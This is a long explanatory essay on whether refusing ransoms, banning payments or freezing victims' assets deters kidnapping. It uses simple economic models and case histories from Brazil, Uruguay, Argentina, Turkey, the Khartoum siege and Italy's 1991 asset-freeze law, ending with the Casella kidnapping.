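# Do No-Concessions Policies and Ransom Bans Reduce Kidnapping and Extortion?

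## How refusing to pay could stop kidnapping, and how to tell whether it does

Extortion means demanding something by threatening a harm that one would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Kidnappers who demand a ransom practise it, as do hijackers who demand the release of prisoners and criminals who lock a company's files and offer to sell back the key. For much of history, people usually responded to a kidnapping by paying. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts that churches in American port towns took up collections to buy sailors back from the Barbary pirates of North Africa, and many people considered ransoming a captive a religious duty. Since the 1970s, several governments have instead refused to bargain with hostage-takers, and some also forbid families, companies or public bodies to pay. They reason that nobody will bother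 to make a threat that gains nothing. If they are right, refusal works by deterrence, which means preventing an act by making it look unprofitable.

People have long disagreed about whether refusing to pay works, and Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) sets out both positions. Supporters of refusal think that if nations stand together and never pay, terrorists will stop seeing hostage-taking as a way to raise money or extract concessions. Some experienced negotiators reply that governments that refuse to talk are repeating old mistakes, and that hostages who could have been freed die as a result. Researchers also disagree. Jenkins, who has studied hostage cases since the early 1970s, mostly at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, finds little evidence that the American refusal deters anyone. But Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions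 should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013.

Those two findings can both be true. Paying may encourage kidnapping even where refusing does not stop it, and some simple arithmetic further on shows how. Jenkins thinks the evidence for encouragement is the stronger of the two, though he admits that he is "on soft ground".

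### Whom each kind of refusal binds

A no-concessions policy is a government's declared refusal to grant hostage-takers anything they demand, such as money, the release of prisoners or a change of policy. It binds only the government. Jenkins stresses that the US government never meant its own policy to stop families or employers from paying. The State Department's 2006 manual "strongly urges" companies and citizens not to pay, but doesn't mention preventing them. A gang that abducts an American engineer and sends its demand to his employer may therefore never encounter the American policy. A government can also refuse to make concessions and still talk to hostage-takers, though American officials have argued for decades about where to draw the line between talking and conceding.

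A ransom ban is a law that forbids victims, their relatives, employers or public bodies to pay. The economic case for a ban is that a family that pays gets the whole benefit, the return of its relative, while strangers bear much of the harm, because the money makes the next kidnapping more attractive. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) reports Block and Tinsley's argument that such a law punishes the victim instead of the criminal. Block and Tinsley grant that a ban may spare other people harm, but still find it hard to justify. Jenkins worries that a ban might only push negotiations underground, and that prosecutors would struggle to bring a case against parents who had paid for their child's release.

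An asset freeze is a court order that blocks the property of a victim and close relatives so that they cannot use it to raise a ransom. In Italy, the authorities could at first choose whether to freeze assets, and from 1991 they were required to. Unlike a ban, which aims to make a family less willing to pay, a freeze makes it less able to, and the state can enforce it without putting anyone on trial. A family may still be able to pay with cash kept at home, help from rich friends or money in an account abroad.

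### The kidnapper's expected gain

All three measures aim at the same quantity, the amount a kidnapper can expect to make:

**expected gain = (chance of payment × ransom) + other benefits − costs − (chance of capture × punishment)**

The costs include food, a hiding place and the guards' time. The punishment is measured as the amount of money the kidnapper would give up to avoid it. A kidnapper who cares only about the average result goes ahead when the total is above zero.

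Suppose three victims in four pay, the ransom is 100, the kidnapper's costs are 10, the police catch one kidnapper in ten, and punishment is as bad as losing 400. The kidnapper expects 75 in ransom and loses 10 in costs and 40 in expected punishment, which leaves a gain of 25. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Situation | Chance of payment | Other benefits | Chance of capture | Expected gain |
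|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | 75 − 10 − 40 = 25 |
| Fewer victims pay | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 40 − 10 − 40 = −10 |
| Police catch more kidnappers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 75 − 10 − 68 = −3 |
| Fewer victims pay, but publicity is worth 30 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.10 | 40 + 30 − 10 − 40 = 20 |

With the numbers used here, kidnapping stops being worthwhile if the chance of payment falls to 0.4, or if the chance of capture rises by seven percentage points while victims pay as often as before. Once the chance of capture passes 0.225, kidnapping would not be worthwhile even if payment were certain. In the United States, according to Jenkins, families of kidnap victims routinely pay, often with help from the FBI, but ordinary criminals still seldom kidnap because the police usually catch those who try and the courts punish them severely.

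With the other numbers at their starting values, kidnapping is profitable as long as more than half of victims pay. If a ban lowered the chance of payment from 0.75 to 0.6, the kidnapper would still gain 10, so he would carry on, and more of his victims' families would refuse to pay. Real kidnappers differ in their costs and their fear of prison, so the effect across a whole country would be gradual. But this threshold shows how paying can encourage kidnapping even though a partly observed ban fails to end it. Where the police are weak, the threshold is much lower. If they catch only one kidnapper in fifty, the chance of payment has to fall below 0.18 before kidnapping becomes unprofitable, and very few bans could achieve that much compliance.

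The last row matters most for terrorism. If holding a hostage brings publicity worth 30, the same fall in payments that stopped the purely commercial kidnapper still leaves this one 20 ahead. If the publicity were worth more than 50, refusing to pay could not deter him, because he would gain even without a ransom. Jenkins lists several such non-monetary rewards, including using hostages to shield a group from bombing, raise its standing above its rivals, or embarrass a government. A group may even make demands it knows the government will reject, so that it can kill the hostages and blame the government's obstinacy.

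The "chance of payment" in the formula is also the kidnapper's estimate, which may differ from what victims actually do. A gang may not have heard of the policy, or may not believe it. Jenkins notes that some terrorists have mistaken rescues and escapes for disguised deals. A gang may also expect somebody else to pay. The Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of attacks, lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, of whom 118 were taken by unknown perpetrators. Jenkins thinks most of these perpetrators were criminal gangs who wanted cash and did not care whether it came from Washington or a family.

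### Selten's kidnapping game

The formula takes the chance of payment and the size of the ransom as given. In 1976 the German economist Reinhard Selten published a small model in which both come out of the bargaining itself. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate it before extending it. There are two players, a kidnapper and the hostage's family, and they move in this order:

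1. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap. If he does not, both sides get zero.
2. If he does, he names a demand, *D*.
3. The family offers an amount *C*, somewhere between nothing and *D*.
4. The kidnapper may lose his temper and kill the hostage. The chance of this is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. It is zero if the family meets the demand in full and *a* if the family offers nothing.
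5. If he keeps his temper, he chooses between taking *C* and releasing the hostage, and killing the hostage anyway.
6. The police catch him with probability *q*, whichever he did.

A kidnapper who releases the hostage and gets away gains the ransom, *C*, and the family loses *C*. If the police catch him after a release, they return the money and he suffers a punishment *X*. If the hostage dies, the family loses *W*. The kidnapper also suffers a loss, which is at least *X* if the police catch him.

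To solve the game one starts at the end and works back. A calm kidnapper never kills, since killing brings no money and can only make his position worse. So the only thing that makes the family pay is the risk that he will *not* be calm. Given that risk, the family does best to meet any demand up to *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*) in full. Above that level it offers less as the demand grows, because each unit of money is now a smaller share of the demand and buys less safety, and beyond a higher limit it offers nothing. The kidnapper therefore asks for exactly the largest sum the family will pay in full, and gets it. Kidnapping is worth his while when

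**_aW_/(1 + _a_) > _qX_**

The left side is the ransom the kidnapper can expect to keep, and the right side is his expected punishment. If *a* = 0.25, *W* = 500, *X* = 400 and *q* = 0.1, he demands about 111 and keeps 100 on average. Subtracting his expected punishment leaves an expected gain of 60.

In this game, better policing raises the ransom demand. If *q* rises to 0.2, the demand rises to 125, because the family has a better chance of getting its money back and will risk more. The larger demand exactly offsets the kidnapper's greater chance of losing the ransom, so he still expects to keep 100. But his expected punishment doubles from 40 to 80, which reduces his expected gain to 20. Once *q* passes 0.25, he no longer kidnaps. Larger ransom demands could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the police are making matters worse.

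Selten's game has no ransom ban, but a simple one is easy to add. Suppose the risk of prosecution or the expense of a secret loan makes paying one unit of ransom as bad for the family as paying two would be without the ban. The largest demand the family will meet then halves, the kidnapper expects to keep 50, and his gain drops from 60 to 10, which is still enough for him to kidnap. A ban that burdens families who still pay therefore makes kidnapping less profitable but does not necessarily end it.

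The model leaves out much, including the kidnapper's preparation costs and the family's anguish during the bargaining. Iqbal and colleagues relax one assumption, that the police are equally likely to catch a kidnapper whether he kills or releases his hostage. Release remains his best choice if the police are more likely to catch kidnappers who kill, but it may not be if they are more likely to catch those who release their hostages.

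### Why a pledge may not deter

In Selten's model, the payer is a family with one relative to save. A government also has to think about later kidnappings, and may be able to commit itself in advance to a policy. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit to never negotiating.

In the model that Sandler and Arce (2003) describe in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, and more spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists weigh their chances of seizing hostages and of getting what they want for them, and attack if they expect to gain. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses. The case for pledging never to concede is that terrorists would then have nothing to gain and would choose not to attack.

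Lapan and Sandler showed that this conclusion rests on conditions that people who defend the pledge seldom spell out:

- **The terrorists believe the pledge, and are right to.** Refusing must always cost the government less than giving in, whoever the hostages turn out to be.
- **Nobody is uncertain about the stakes.** In practice a government cannot know beforehand whom the terrorists will seize, and so cannot know what refusal will cost it. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage games, points out that neither side knows the other's resources either.
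- **The terrorists gain only from concessions.** A group that values publicity or martyrdom may attack although it fully believes the pledge.
- **Protection is good enough to stop attempts from succeeding.** Laster objects that countries with firm pledges and very large security budgets still suffer attacks.

Sandler and Arce, in a later survey chapter in *Terrorism*, count at least five such assumptions and judge that they seldom hold in practice. This is a strong argument against the claim that a pledge will end hostage-taking, but a weaker one against the claim that it will reduce it. If some kidnappers want only money and partly believe the government, the pledge lowers their expected gain, and a few of them will stop kidnapping.

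The condition about belief is the hardest to meet, because a promise to refuse is difficult to keep once a real victim is in danger and paying looks better. Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose giving in would do a government 50 units of harm, through embarrassment and encouragement to later kidnappers. The government will keep its word if refusing over one little-known hostage would do 30 units of harm, but not if the hostages are a class of schoolchildren and refusing would do 200. Sandler and Arce cite Israel, which was ready to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren captured at Maalot in May 1974 despite its declared policy of not negotiating, and the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Terrorists can work out when a government is likely to give in, which gives them a reason to go after the hostages it can least bear to lose.

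One remedy is to make the promise harder to break. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for officials who give in. Another remedy is reputation, which Lapan and Sandler considered in a version of their model with several rounds. A government that expects many more kidnappings has more to lose from being seen to yield in the current one. Laster complains that Lapan and Sandler did not work this version out in detail, and builds on a 2008 model by Nax with two types of terrorist. One takes hostages only if he expects the government to bargain. The other takes them regardless and kills them even if the government meets his demands. A reputation for firmness can influence only the first type, and a government does not know in advance which type it faces.

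A ransom ban takes the decision to pay away from the family, but officials still have to enforce it. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge a widow who tried to save her husband may be tempted to relent, much like a minister who promised never to bargain. A mandatory asset freeze leaves the least opportunity to relent, because it blocks the family's property before anyone has had to decide about a ransom.

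### Why the effect is hard to measure

In theory, refusing to pay can work in some conditions and fail in others, and only the record of actual cases can show which conditions have been common. That record is hard to interpret, partly because kidnappings of Americans are rare. The 356 American victims over 47 years average about eight a year, with yearly totals between one and 19. If kidnappings occurred independently at that average rate, chance alone would move the count between roughly three and 13 in most years. If a policy prevented a quarter of them, lowering the average from eight to six, it would take about 14 years of figures before the change and another 14 after it to see the difference clearly, and whole wars can begin and end in that time. The database starts in 1970, only three years before the American policy began in 1973.

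Payments are also often secret. Families, companies and governments have reasons to deny paying, so a researcher may record a refusal when a ransom was paid. A ban makes the records even less reliable, because relatives who plan to pay illegally have a reason not to report the kidnapping at all. If 100 kidnappings take place each year, and families report 80 of them before a ban and 50 after it, the official count falls by more than a third even though the number of kidnappings has not changed.

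The timing of bans can also mislead, because legislators tend to act after an unusually bad year, and such years tend to be followed by ordinary ones. If a country that averages eight kidnappings a year has 15 in one year, passes a law, and returns to eight the next, kidnappings will have nearly halved even if the law had no effect. A government alarmed enough to pass a ban will probably also hire detectives, lengthen sentences and set up special units. The chance of payment and the chance of capture in the formula then change together, and researchers cannot separate their effects by counting kidnappings. Jenkins thinks that in most places kidnapping declined because the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their groups, whatever the official policy on concessions.

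Attackers also adapt when a target stops paying or becomes harder to reach, by shifting to other victims, places or methods. This is called displacement. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists turned at once from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping people. A government's refusal to pay can have the same result if it sends kidnappers from diplomats to company executives, and a study that counts only diplomats will then make the policy look successful. Comparing countries can mislead even more. Suppose two neighbours each have 100 kidnappings a year, one of them bans ransoms, and ten kidnappings move across the border. The country with the ban now has 90 and its neighbour has 110, a gap of 20 that looks like a large effect even though the total hasn't changed.

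To tell whether a no-concessions policy reduces kidnapping, researchers would need to know how many kidnappings would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Critics and defenders can therefore interpret the same figures differently. Terrorists have kept seizing Americans since 1973, which looks like failure, but a defender can always answer that they would otherwise have seized more. Statistical studies try to estimate this number by comparing countries or periods that differ in how often governments gave in, and the results depend on which cases are included and what else the researchers adjust for. *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), a review by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found both the theories and the evidence inconclusive. Its title is the hypothesis it tested, and "VEOs" are "violent extremist organizations".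 In one model it discusses, concessions work against groups that dislike risk but fail against groups that accept it.

Hostage deaths and the money that reaches kidnappers also matter, not just the number of kidnappings. If a policy cut kidnappings from 100 to 80 but doubled the share of hostages who died from 5% to 10%, deaths would rise from five to eight. Refusing to pay can do some good even if it deters nobody, since a group can't use a ransom it never receives to buy weapons for its next attack.

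Researchers can still judge a particular case by checking for each step through which refusal would deter kidnapping. Victims must pay less often or pay smaller sums, or kidnappers must at least come to believe that they will. If families kept paying as before and the gangs knew it, a ban cannot explain a fall in kidnapping, even if the dates match. If payments fell and the police caught no more kidnappers than before, the case for the ban is much stronger, provided that the gangs did not simply move to other victims. This test depends most on the payment rate, the share of victims who pay, but that is also the figure that a ban gives people the strongest reason to falsify.

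## Kidnapped diplomats and executives in South America, and the origin of the American policy

Between 1969 and the mid-1970s, left-wing guerrillas in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina kidnapped diplomats, officials and company executives. Brazil's government freed prisoners to get the hostages back. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina refused to free prisoners, but companies in Argentina paid ransoms. These responses are easier to compare than most because the three countries border one another and their guerrillas operated in cities, wanted revolution and copied each other's methods.

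### Brazil frees prisoners

In September 1969, guerrillas in Rio de Janeiro seized the American ambassador, Charles Burke Elbrick, and demanded the release of 15 imprisoned comrades. The Brazilian government decided to agree before it heard what Washington wanted. As Jenkins recounts, three more successful kidnappings followed in 1970. The government met the demands of the guerrillas who took the Japanese consul general in São Paulo, then freed 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, more than four times as many as for Elbrick about 15 months earlier. Guerrillas also tried to take the American consul in Porto Alegre, Curtis Cutter, but he drove through their roadblock and escaped with a bullet wound in his back, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2013), a magazine for American diplomats.

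Supporters of refusal would predict the rise in the number of prisoners demanded, although the government was also arresting more guerrillas, which gave their comrades more prisoners to ask for. After each exchange, the police cracked down on the groups responsible. They reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, while the government freed 125 prisoners for all three ambassadors. Many of the 8,000 may have had nothing to do with the guerrillas, since arbitrary arrests were common. Torture was also common, and the government restored the death penalty. The guerrillas had won every negotiation, but the crackdowns destroyed them. In the kidnapper's formula, the chance of a concession stayed high while the chance of capture and the severity of the punishment rose.

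### Uruguay refuses

The first kidnappings by Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas did more to embarrass the government than to raise money for the group. According to *The Mitrione Kidnapping in Uruguay* (Ronfeldt, 1987), a RAND case study based on embassy cables and interviews, the Tupamaros held the head of the state electricity and telephone company for five days in 1968 and apparently asked for no ransom. The next year they held a banker for 73 days and released him in return for $60,000 in donations to a workers' hospital and a primary school.

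In March 1970, President Jorge Pacheco declared that Uruguay would not give in if anyone kidnapped a foreign diplomat. On 31 July, the Tupamaros seized the Brazilian consul and Dan Mitrione, an American adviser to the Uruguayan police, and demanded the release of about 150 prisoners.

Pacheco's pledge had failed to deter the Tupamaros, and Ronfeldt's account suggests two reasons. Besides the release of prisoners, they hoped to cause a cabinet crisis and provoke Brazil or Argentina into intervening, which they thought would rouse Uruguayans to revolution. The pledge was also less firm than it sounded. In June, Uruguay's foreign minister had privately told the American ambassador that the best policy was to refuse in public and consider each case separately. After Mitrione's death, Uruguay's ambassador in Washington said that the government had always meant to decide case by case if the hostage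 was an American official. The Tupamaros had infiltrated many government institutions and may have known that the pledge was not firm.

Pacheco did refuse, and for most of the crisis he would not even communicate with the kidnappers. He had a legal reason to refuse, since the courts held most of the prisoners and he could not release them on his own authority. American officials urged him to open a channel, and President Richard Nixon sent him a personal letter. The State Department was prepared to contribute secretly to a "reward" for information, which would have been close to a ransom. The American embassy staff predicted that if Pacheco rejected the demand outright, the Tupamaros would probably kill their hostages, if only to keep their threats believable.

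On 7 August the police captured several Tupamaro leaders, including the group's founder, Raúl Sendic. Three days later, Mitrione's captors killed him. Sendic said in 1987 that the leaders had decided to hold Mitrione indefinitely if the government kept refusing. The arrests cut them off from the men guarding him, who did not know what to do when the deadline came and carried out the threat.

In Selten's game, a calm kidnapper never kills, because a dead hostage brings him no money. The embassy's prediction suggests a motive for killing that the game leaves out. A group that plans more kidnappings has a reputation to protect, just as a government does, and if it releases a hostage for nothing, people will take its next threat less seriously.

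The killing horrified Uruguayans and lost the Tupamaros much of their public sympathy, but the kidnappings continued. The group had already taken Claude Fly, an American agricultural adviser, on 7 August, and in January 1971 it seized the British ambassador, Geoffrey Jackson. The government still released no prisoners. The Tupamaros let Fly go after about seven months, when he had a heart attack, and the Brazilian consul after six, reportedly because his family had paid. They freed Jackson after eight months, saying that they no longer needed him because 106 of their comrades had just escaped from prison. His release looked like a victory for refusing concessions, and Britain has kept to a no-concessions policy ever since. In 2002, however, a British newspaper reported that his freedom had cost £42,000, in a secret deal brokered by Salvador Allende, then president of Chile.

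The army took over the campaign against the Tupamaros and had crushed them by mid-1972, using torture, arbitrary arrests and death squads.

### Argentina's companies pay

Argentina's government also refused to make concessions and banned ransoms, but it rarely interfered when companies negotiated, and companies routinely paid. Jenkins traces how the guerrillas learned that companies would pay. In May 1971, a group that had seized some executives asked their company to pay for things like food for poor neighbourhoods, and the company agreed. The next kidnappers made demands of both government and company. They wanted prisoners freed, dismissed workers rehired, and $1 million spent on shoes and school supplies for poor children. The government rejected the demands and sent the police to find the hideout, and the hostage died in the rescue attempt. In 1972, another group asked only for cash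 and received it.

Rescue attempts of this kind were the main danger to hostages in the period. *Numbered Lives* (Jenkins, Johnson and Ronfeldt, 1977) examined 77 international hostage incidents and found that rescue attempts accounted for 79% of the hostage deaths.

Ransom demands in Argentina soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A chronology in *Focus on Terrorism* (2021) lists the $14.2 million that Exxon paid for a refinery manager whom guerrillas kidnapped in December 1973. The Tupamaros, who raised most of their money by robbing banks, needed about 30 robberies to collect $1 million, so they would have needed more than 400 to match Exxon's ransom. After guerrillas held one Coca-Cola executive for ransom, kidnappers took two more in quick succession. Many foreign companies brought their expatriate staff home, and the kidnappers turned to local employees, for whom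 the companies felt equally obliged to pay.

Jenkins thinks the government's refusal may have diverted the guerrillas from officials to executives instead of deterring them. The order of events is consistent with this kind of displacement. A demand on a company succeeded, then a demand on the government failed, and after that the guerrillas concentrated on companies. But they might have done the same without any government policy, because companies had far more cash to give and a growing guerrilla army needed money. The government's position may have made its own officials less attractive as hostages, but it didn't reduce the ransom kidnappers could get from a company such as Exxon.

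### Why kidnapping declined in all three

In 1972, the State Department asked RAND for help with negotiating strategy, and RAND's researchers studied hostage cases in nine countries. In 1975, Jenkins and his colleague Ralph Strauch reported that they had found no persuasive evidence that refusing concessions deterred kidnappers. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in all three South American countries. Their governments had followed different policies on concessions, but all of them had destroyed the guerrilla groups, and Jenkins and Strauch considered this the most powerful cause of the decline. Jenkins recalls that the finding led to some frank exchanges with Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, but American policy did not change.

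Another RAND study, *Political Kidnappings in Turkey, 1971-1972* (Krahenbuhl, 1977), came to a similar conclusion. When guerrillas kidnapped four American airmen in March 1971, Turkey would do no more than broadcast a summary of their manifesto. The kidnappers fled and left the airmen unharmed. Over the next 13 months, however, guerrillas kidnapped and killed an Israeli diplomat, then seized three NATO technicians to try to save three comrades sentenced to death for kidnapping the airmen. All three technicians and nine of their captors died. Krahenbuhl attributes the end of the kidnappings to relentless pursuit of the guerrillas under martial law, which lasted more than two years in much of the country.

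Brazil made concessions to kidnappers every time and kidnapping still ended, so a government can defeat kidnappers without refusing concessions. Uruguay refused and the Tupamaros took more hostages, so refusal doesn't reliably stop a group that is already kidnapping. The comparison doesn't show that refusal made no difference, though, because every one of these governments also hunted down the guerrillas. Nobody knows what would have happened if Uruguay had refused without sending in the army, or if Brazil had freed the prisoners and left the groups alone. The decline in kidnapping is also not a reason to adopt these governments' methods. Argentina's "dirty war", from 1974 to 1983, was a campaign against all opponents of the military regime, most of whom had never kidnapped anyone.

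The countries' results were also not independent of each other. The Tupamaros demanded the release of 150 prisoners only weeks after Brazil had released 40. In March 1971, the British magazine The Spectator (1971) counted 17 diplomats, officials and politicians kidnapped in seven countries. Three cases were still open. In the other 14, governments had given in to the kidnappers eight times, and the kidnappers had released their hostages unconditionally twice and murdered them four times. A guerrilla judging by that record would have thought he had a better than even chance of success, whatever Pacheco had announced. If Brazil's concessions encouraged kidnapping in Uruguay, comparing the countries makes refusal look less effective than it was.

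Ronfeldt concludes that Uruguay's refusal did not deter later kidnappings, but he also notes that the Tupamaros eventually switched from kidnapping for extortion to kidnapping local people for what they called revolutionary justice. A group might well make that switch after learning that the government would not pay. The switch is weak evidence for deterrence, because the victims were no better off, but it fits the theory that refusal removes one motive for kidnapping and leaves others in place.

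The evidence that paying encouraged kidnappers is somewhat better. Demands rose after payments in both Brazil and Argentina, and in Argentina the guerrillas kept returning to the companies that paid.

### How the United States came to refuse

When guerrillas kidnapped Elbrick in 1969, the United States had no policy against concessions. It held that host governments must protect foreign diplomats and do whatever was necessary to free any who were taken hostage. With tacit American approval, Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico and the Dominican Republic released prisoners in exchange for American diplomats. *Action Memorandum From Deputy Under Secretary of State for Administration (Macomber)*, a 1970 paper on how to discourage kidnappers, described American policy as giving priority to the captive's life. Secretary of State William Rogers decided to deal with cases as they came for the time being, according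 to a summary in the State Department's *Policy Towards Kidnapping of U.S. Officials Abroad, April 1970-April 1971*. Rogers also wanted the country to look tough. Jenkins remembers him privately calling for a "masculine policy" and slamming his fist into his palm.

During the Mitrione crisis, Washington worried mainly that Uruguay would give up and leave the United States to bargain with the Tupamaros. Jenkins thinks the no-concessions policy was originally meant to prevent this. If the United States refused to bargain, the host government could not leave the bargaining to it.

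But officials were already talking about deterrence. On the day of Mitrione's death, a State Department spokesman denied that the US government had pressed Uruguay to meet all the kidnappers' demands, and said that meeting them would only encourage others to kidnap Americans. He was defending the government after a hostage had died, and his colleagues had spent the previous ten days looking for a way to get Mitrione back. Seven months later, when the kidnappers of the airmen in Turkey demanded $400,000, the US government told its ambassador it would not pay. Krahenbuhl says the State Department had been rethinking its policy for some time, while Jenkins believes attitudes had simply hardened as kidnappings multiplied.

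The refusal became a general rule because of a siege in Sudan. On 1 March 1973, eight members of the Palestinian group Black September stormed a diplomatic reception at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. They took five hostages, including the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, and his deputy, George Curtis Moore. They demanded the release of prisoners in several countries, among them Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. The next day a reporter asked Nixon about Sirhan. *The President's News Conference* (1973) records his reply about giving in to blackmail: "we cannot do so and we will not do so". He added that Macomber was on his way to Khartoum for discussions. The gunmen heard about the American refusal on the radio, and that evening they killed Noel, Moore and a Belgian diplomat.

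The Foreign Service Journal (2009) criticised Nixon for announcing his refusal so publicly before Macomber had arrived. But the CIA's *The Seizure of the Saudi Arabian Embassy in Khartoum* (1973) concluded that the planners never expected their prisoners to be released and intended the Western diplomats to die. They wanted to damage American peace efforts in the Middle East and make their threats credible again after a failed operation in Bangkok in December 1972. The gunmen had also received a coded radio message from their leaders before the killings. Nixon's words may have affected the timing, but the CIA's evidence suggests that a softer answer would probably not have saved the hostages.

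Nixon had answered a question about one prisoner, Robert Kennedy's killer, whom no American president could easily have freed. Jenkins says that officials nevertheless turned the answer into a general policy without reviewing the alternatives. About two years later, Ingersoll wrote in *Memorandum From the Acting Secretary of State (Ingersoll) to President Ford* that the government mainly wanted to deter terrorists, by putting legal and physical barriers in their way and punishing those who struck. He noted that the United States had not paid ransom for its own personnel. But he wrote that the main aim once a kidnapping had happened was the hostages' safe return, and the guidelines he described still included arguments both for and against paying ransoms and releasing prisoners.

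The writer who recalled Cutter's escape in the Foreign Service Journal in 2013 thought that the new policy had at first seemed to abandon diplomats, but had protected them in the long run by removing the reward for kidnapping them. That may be true, but the destruction of the guerrilla groups would explain diplomats' greater safety in South America just as well. For Americans in general, any protection is hard to see in the figures before 2001, and Brandt and colleagues find the strongest effects after that year. The Global Terrorism Database lists 78 Americans kidnapped in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even with one year of the 1990s missing. Many of the victims in the 1990s were in Colombia, where the kidnappers mostly wanted cash and could get it from families and employers.

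## Italy's freeze on victims' family assets

Italy is a better place than South America to test whether keeping money from kidnappers stops them, because most of Italy's kidnappers wanted only money, while South America's guerrillas also wanted revolution. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, compiled a database of 654 kidnappings from police records and earlier books. They attribute 448 to groups from Calabria, the region at the toe of Italy, and presume that these groups belonged to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Nearly three-quarters of the Calabrian groups' kidnappings took place in other regions. The gangs often seized people in the rich north and hid them in the Aspromonte mountains, more than a thousand kilometres away. Across all groups, the kidnappers released 440 hostages, the police or others freed 94, 41 escaped and 79 died.

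Kidnapping also paid for other crimes. The 'Ndrangheta spent ransoms on lorries and diggers for its building firms, then on smuggled cigarettes and drugs, according to a 1998 report by parliament's Antimafia Commission (reprinted in part in Mazzenzana, 2017, *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*). Residents of the Calabrian town of Bovalino call one neighbourhood "Paul Getty", after the American oil magnate's grandson, who was released in 1973 for a ransom of 1.7 billion lire.

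### What the law froze and whom it punished

The government issued an emergency decree on 15 January 1991, and parliament converted it into Law 82 on 15 March. *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (Giustizia.it, 1991) requires a prosecutor who opens a case of kidnapping for ransom to ask a judge to freeze the property of the victim, the victim's spouse, and any relatives or in-laws who live with them. The judge must grant the request, and may also freeze other people's property if there is good reason to think it could help pay the ransom. A freeze lasts up to a year and can be renewed, but it ends when the kidnapping does.

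The owners can keep using and managing their assets, so a family firm need not close. They can't turn a house or factory into cash without permission, but a judge can let them sell assets for family, professional or business reasons.

In effect, Italy combined an asset freeze on the victim's household with a ransom ban on outsiders who might help it. Helping to get a ransom to the kidnappers is a crime, but the law exempts people acting on behalf of a close relative. A son who empties a hidden safe to save his father would not be punished, while a family friend who lends the money could be prosecuted, and the loan would be void.

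Two other provisions made the freeze harder to evade. Italian citizens who insure themselves or others against paying a ransom in Italy, even with a foreign insurer, face one to three years in prison. People who know about a kidnapping and fail to report it face up to three years, though the law again exempts close relatives. The freeze gave families a new reason to keep a kidnapping secret, and this exemption let them do so without risking punishment.

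The law also allows the state to pay a "controlled" ransom. A prosecutor can ask a judge to authorise one if it would help to gather important evidence or to identify or catch the kidnappers. Police can then delay arrests while they follow the money.

Before Law 82, some magistrates had long frozen relatives' property by invoking their general duty to stop a crime from having further consequences, according to Senator Fumagalli Carulli's (1996) bill to amend the law, *Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione*. Law 82 made the freeze compulsory for the victim's household and left it optional for relatives living elsewhere.

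Fumagalli Carulli thought the compulsory freeze had a serious drawback, because kidnappers have less reason to talk to a family that has nothing to offer. Kidnappers who negotiate have to write letters, make telephone calls and meet people, and they make mistakes that help the police catch them. She gives the example of Patrizia Tacchella, an eight-year-old whom a group of struggling businessmen kidnapped near Verona in January 1990 and held until April. Her bill would have kept the freeze only as a penalty for people who withheld information from the police. The provision for controlled payments partly meets her objection, since it lets the police keep a negotiation going, but the family then has to trust the magistrate who froze its money.

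### The Casella kidnapping

A case from before the law shows how little trust there could be. In January 1988, an 'Ndrangheta gang kidnapped Cesare Casella in the northern city of Pavia and took him to the Aspromonte. He was held for 743 days. Barbieri and Mete reconstruct the case using documents and help from Vincenzo Calia, the magistrate who ran the investigation, so their account probably reflects his view.

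The gang first demanded eight billion lire, about eight million euros in 2021 money, and then came down to one billion. The family's representative delivered that sum in Calabria in August 1988. The gang kept Casella, called the billion a first instalment and demanded two billion more. The new demand rose to five billion by June 1989, then fell back to one billion. A police official later told the Antimafia Commission that Calabrian kidnappers had broken agreements like this several times, and that he knew of no Sardinian gang that had done so.

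Calia took over after the first payment and froze the relatives' bank accounts. The family's attempts to make a second payment failed, and the kidnappers went silent for a long time. In the summer of 1989 Casella's mother, Angela Montagna, travelled to the area where she believed the gang was holding him. She asked the local mothers for help, and newspapers in Italy and abroad printed a photograph of her in chains in the main square of Locri.

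A special police unit advised against an armed operation in mountains that the kidnappers controlled. It suggested paying the second instalment, a payment that another part of the state had tried to prevent. Calia turned to the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, whose special unit was willing to act. On Christmas Eve 1989, the kidnappers came to collect a ransom from an armoured copy of the car they had specified, with one carabiniere at the wheel and another in the boot. After a gunfight, the Carabinieri captured Giuseppe Strangio, a known mafia criminal, who then sent messages from prison urging the gang to keep Casella alive. On 30 January 1990, Casella worked himself loose from the stake that held him and walked to a nearby house.

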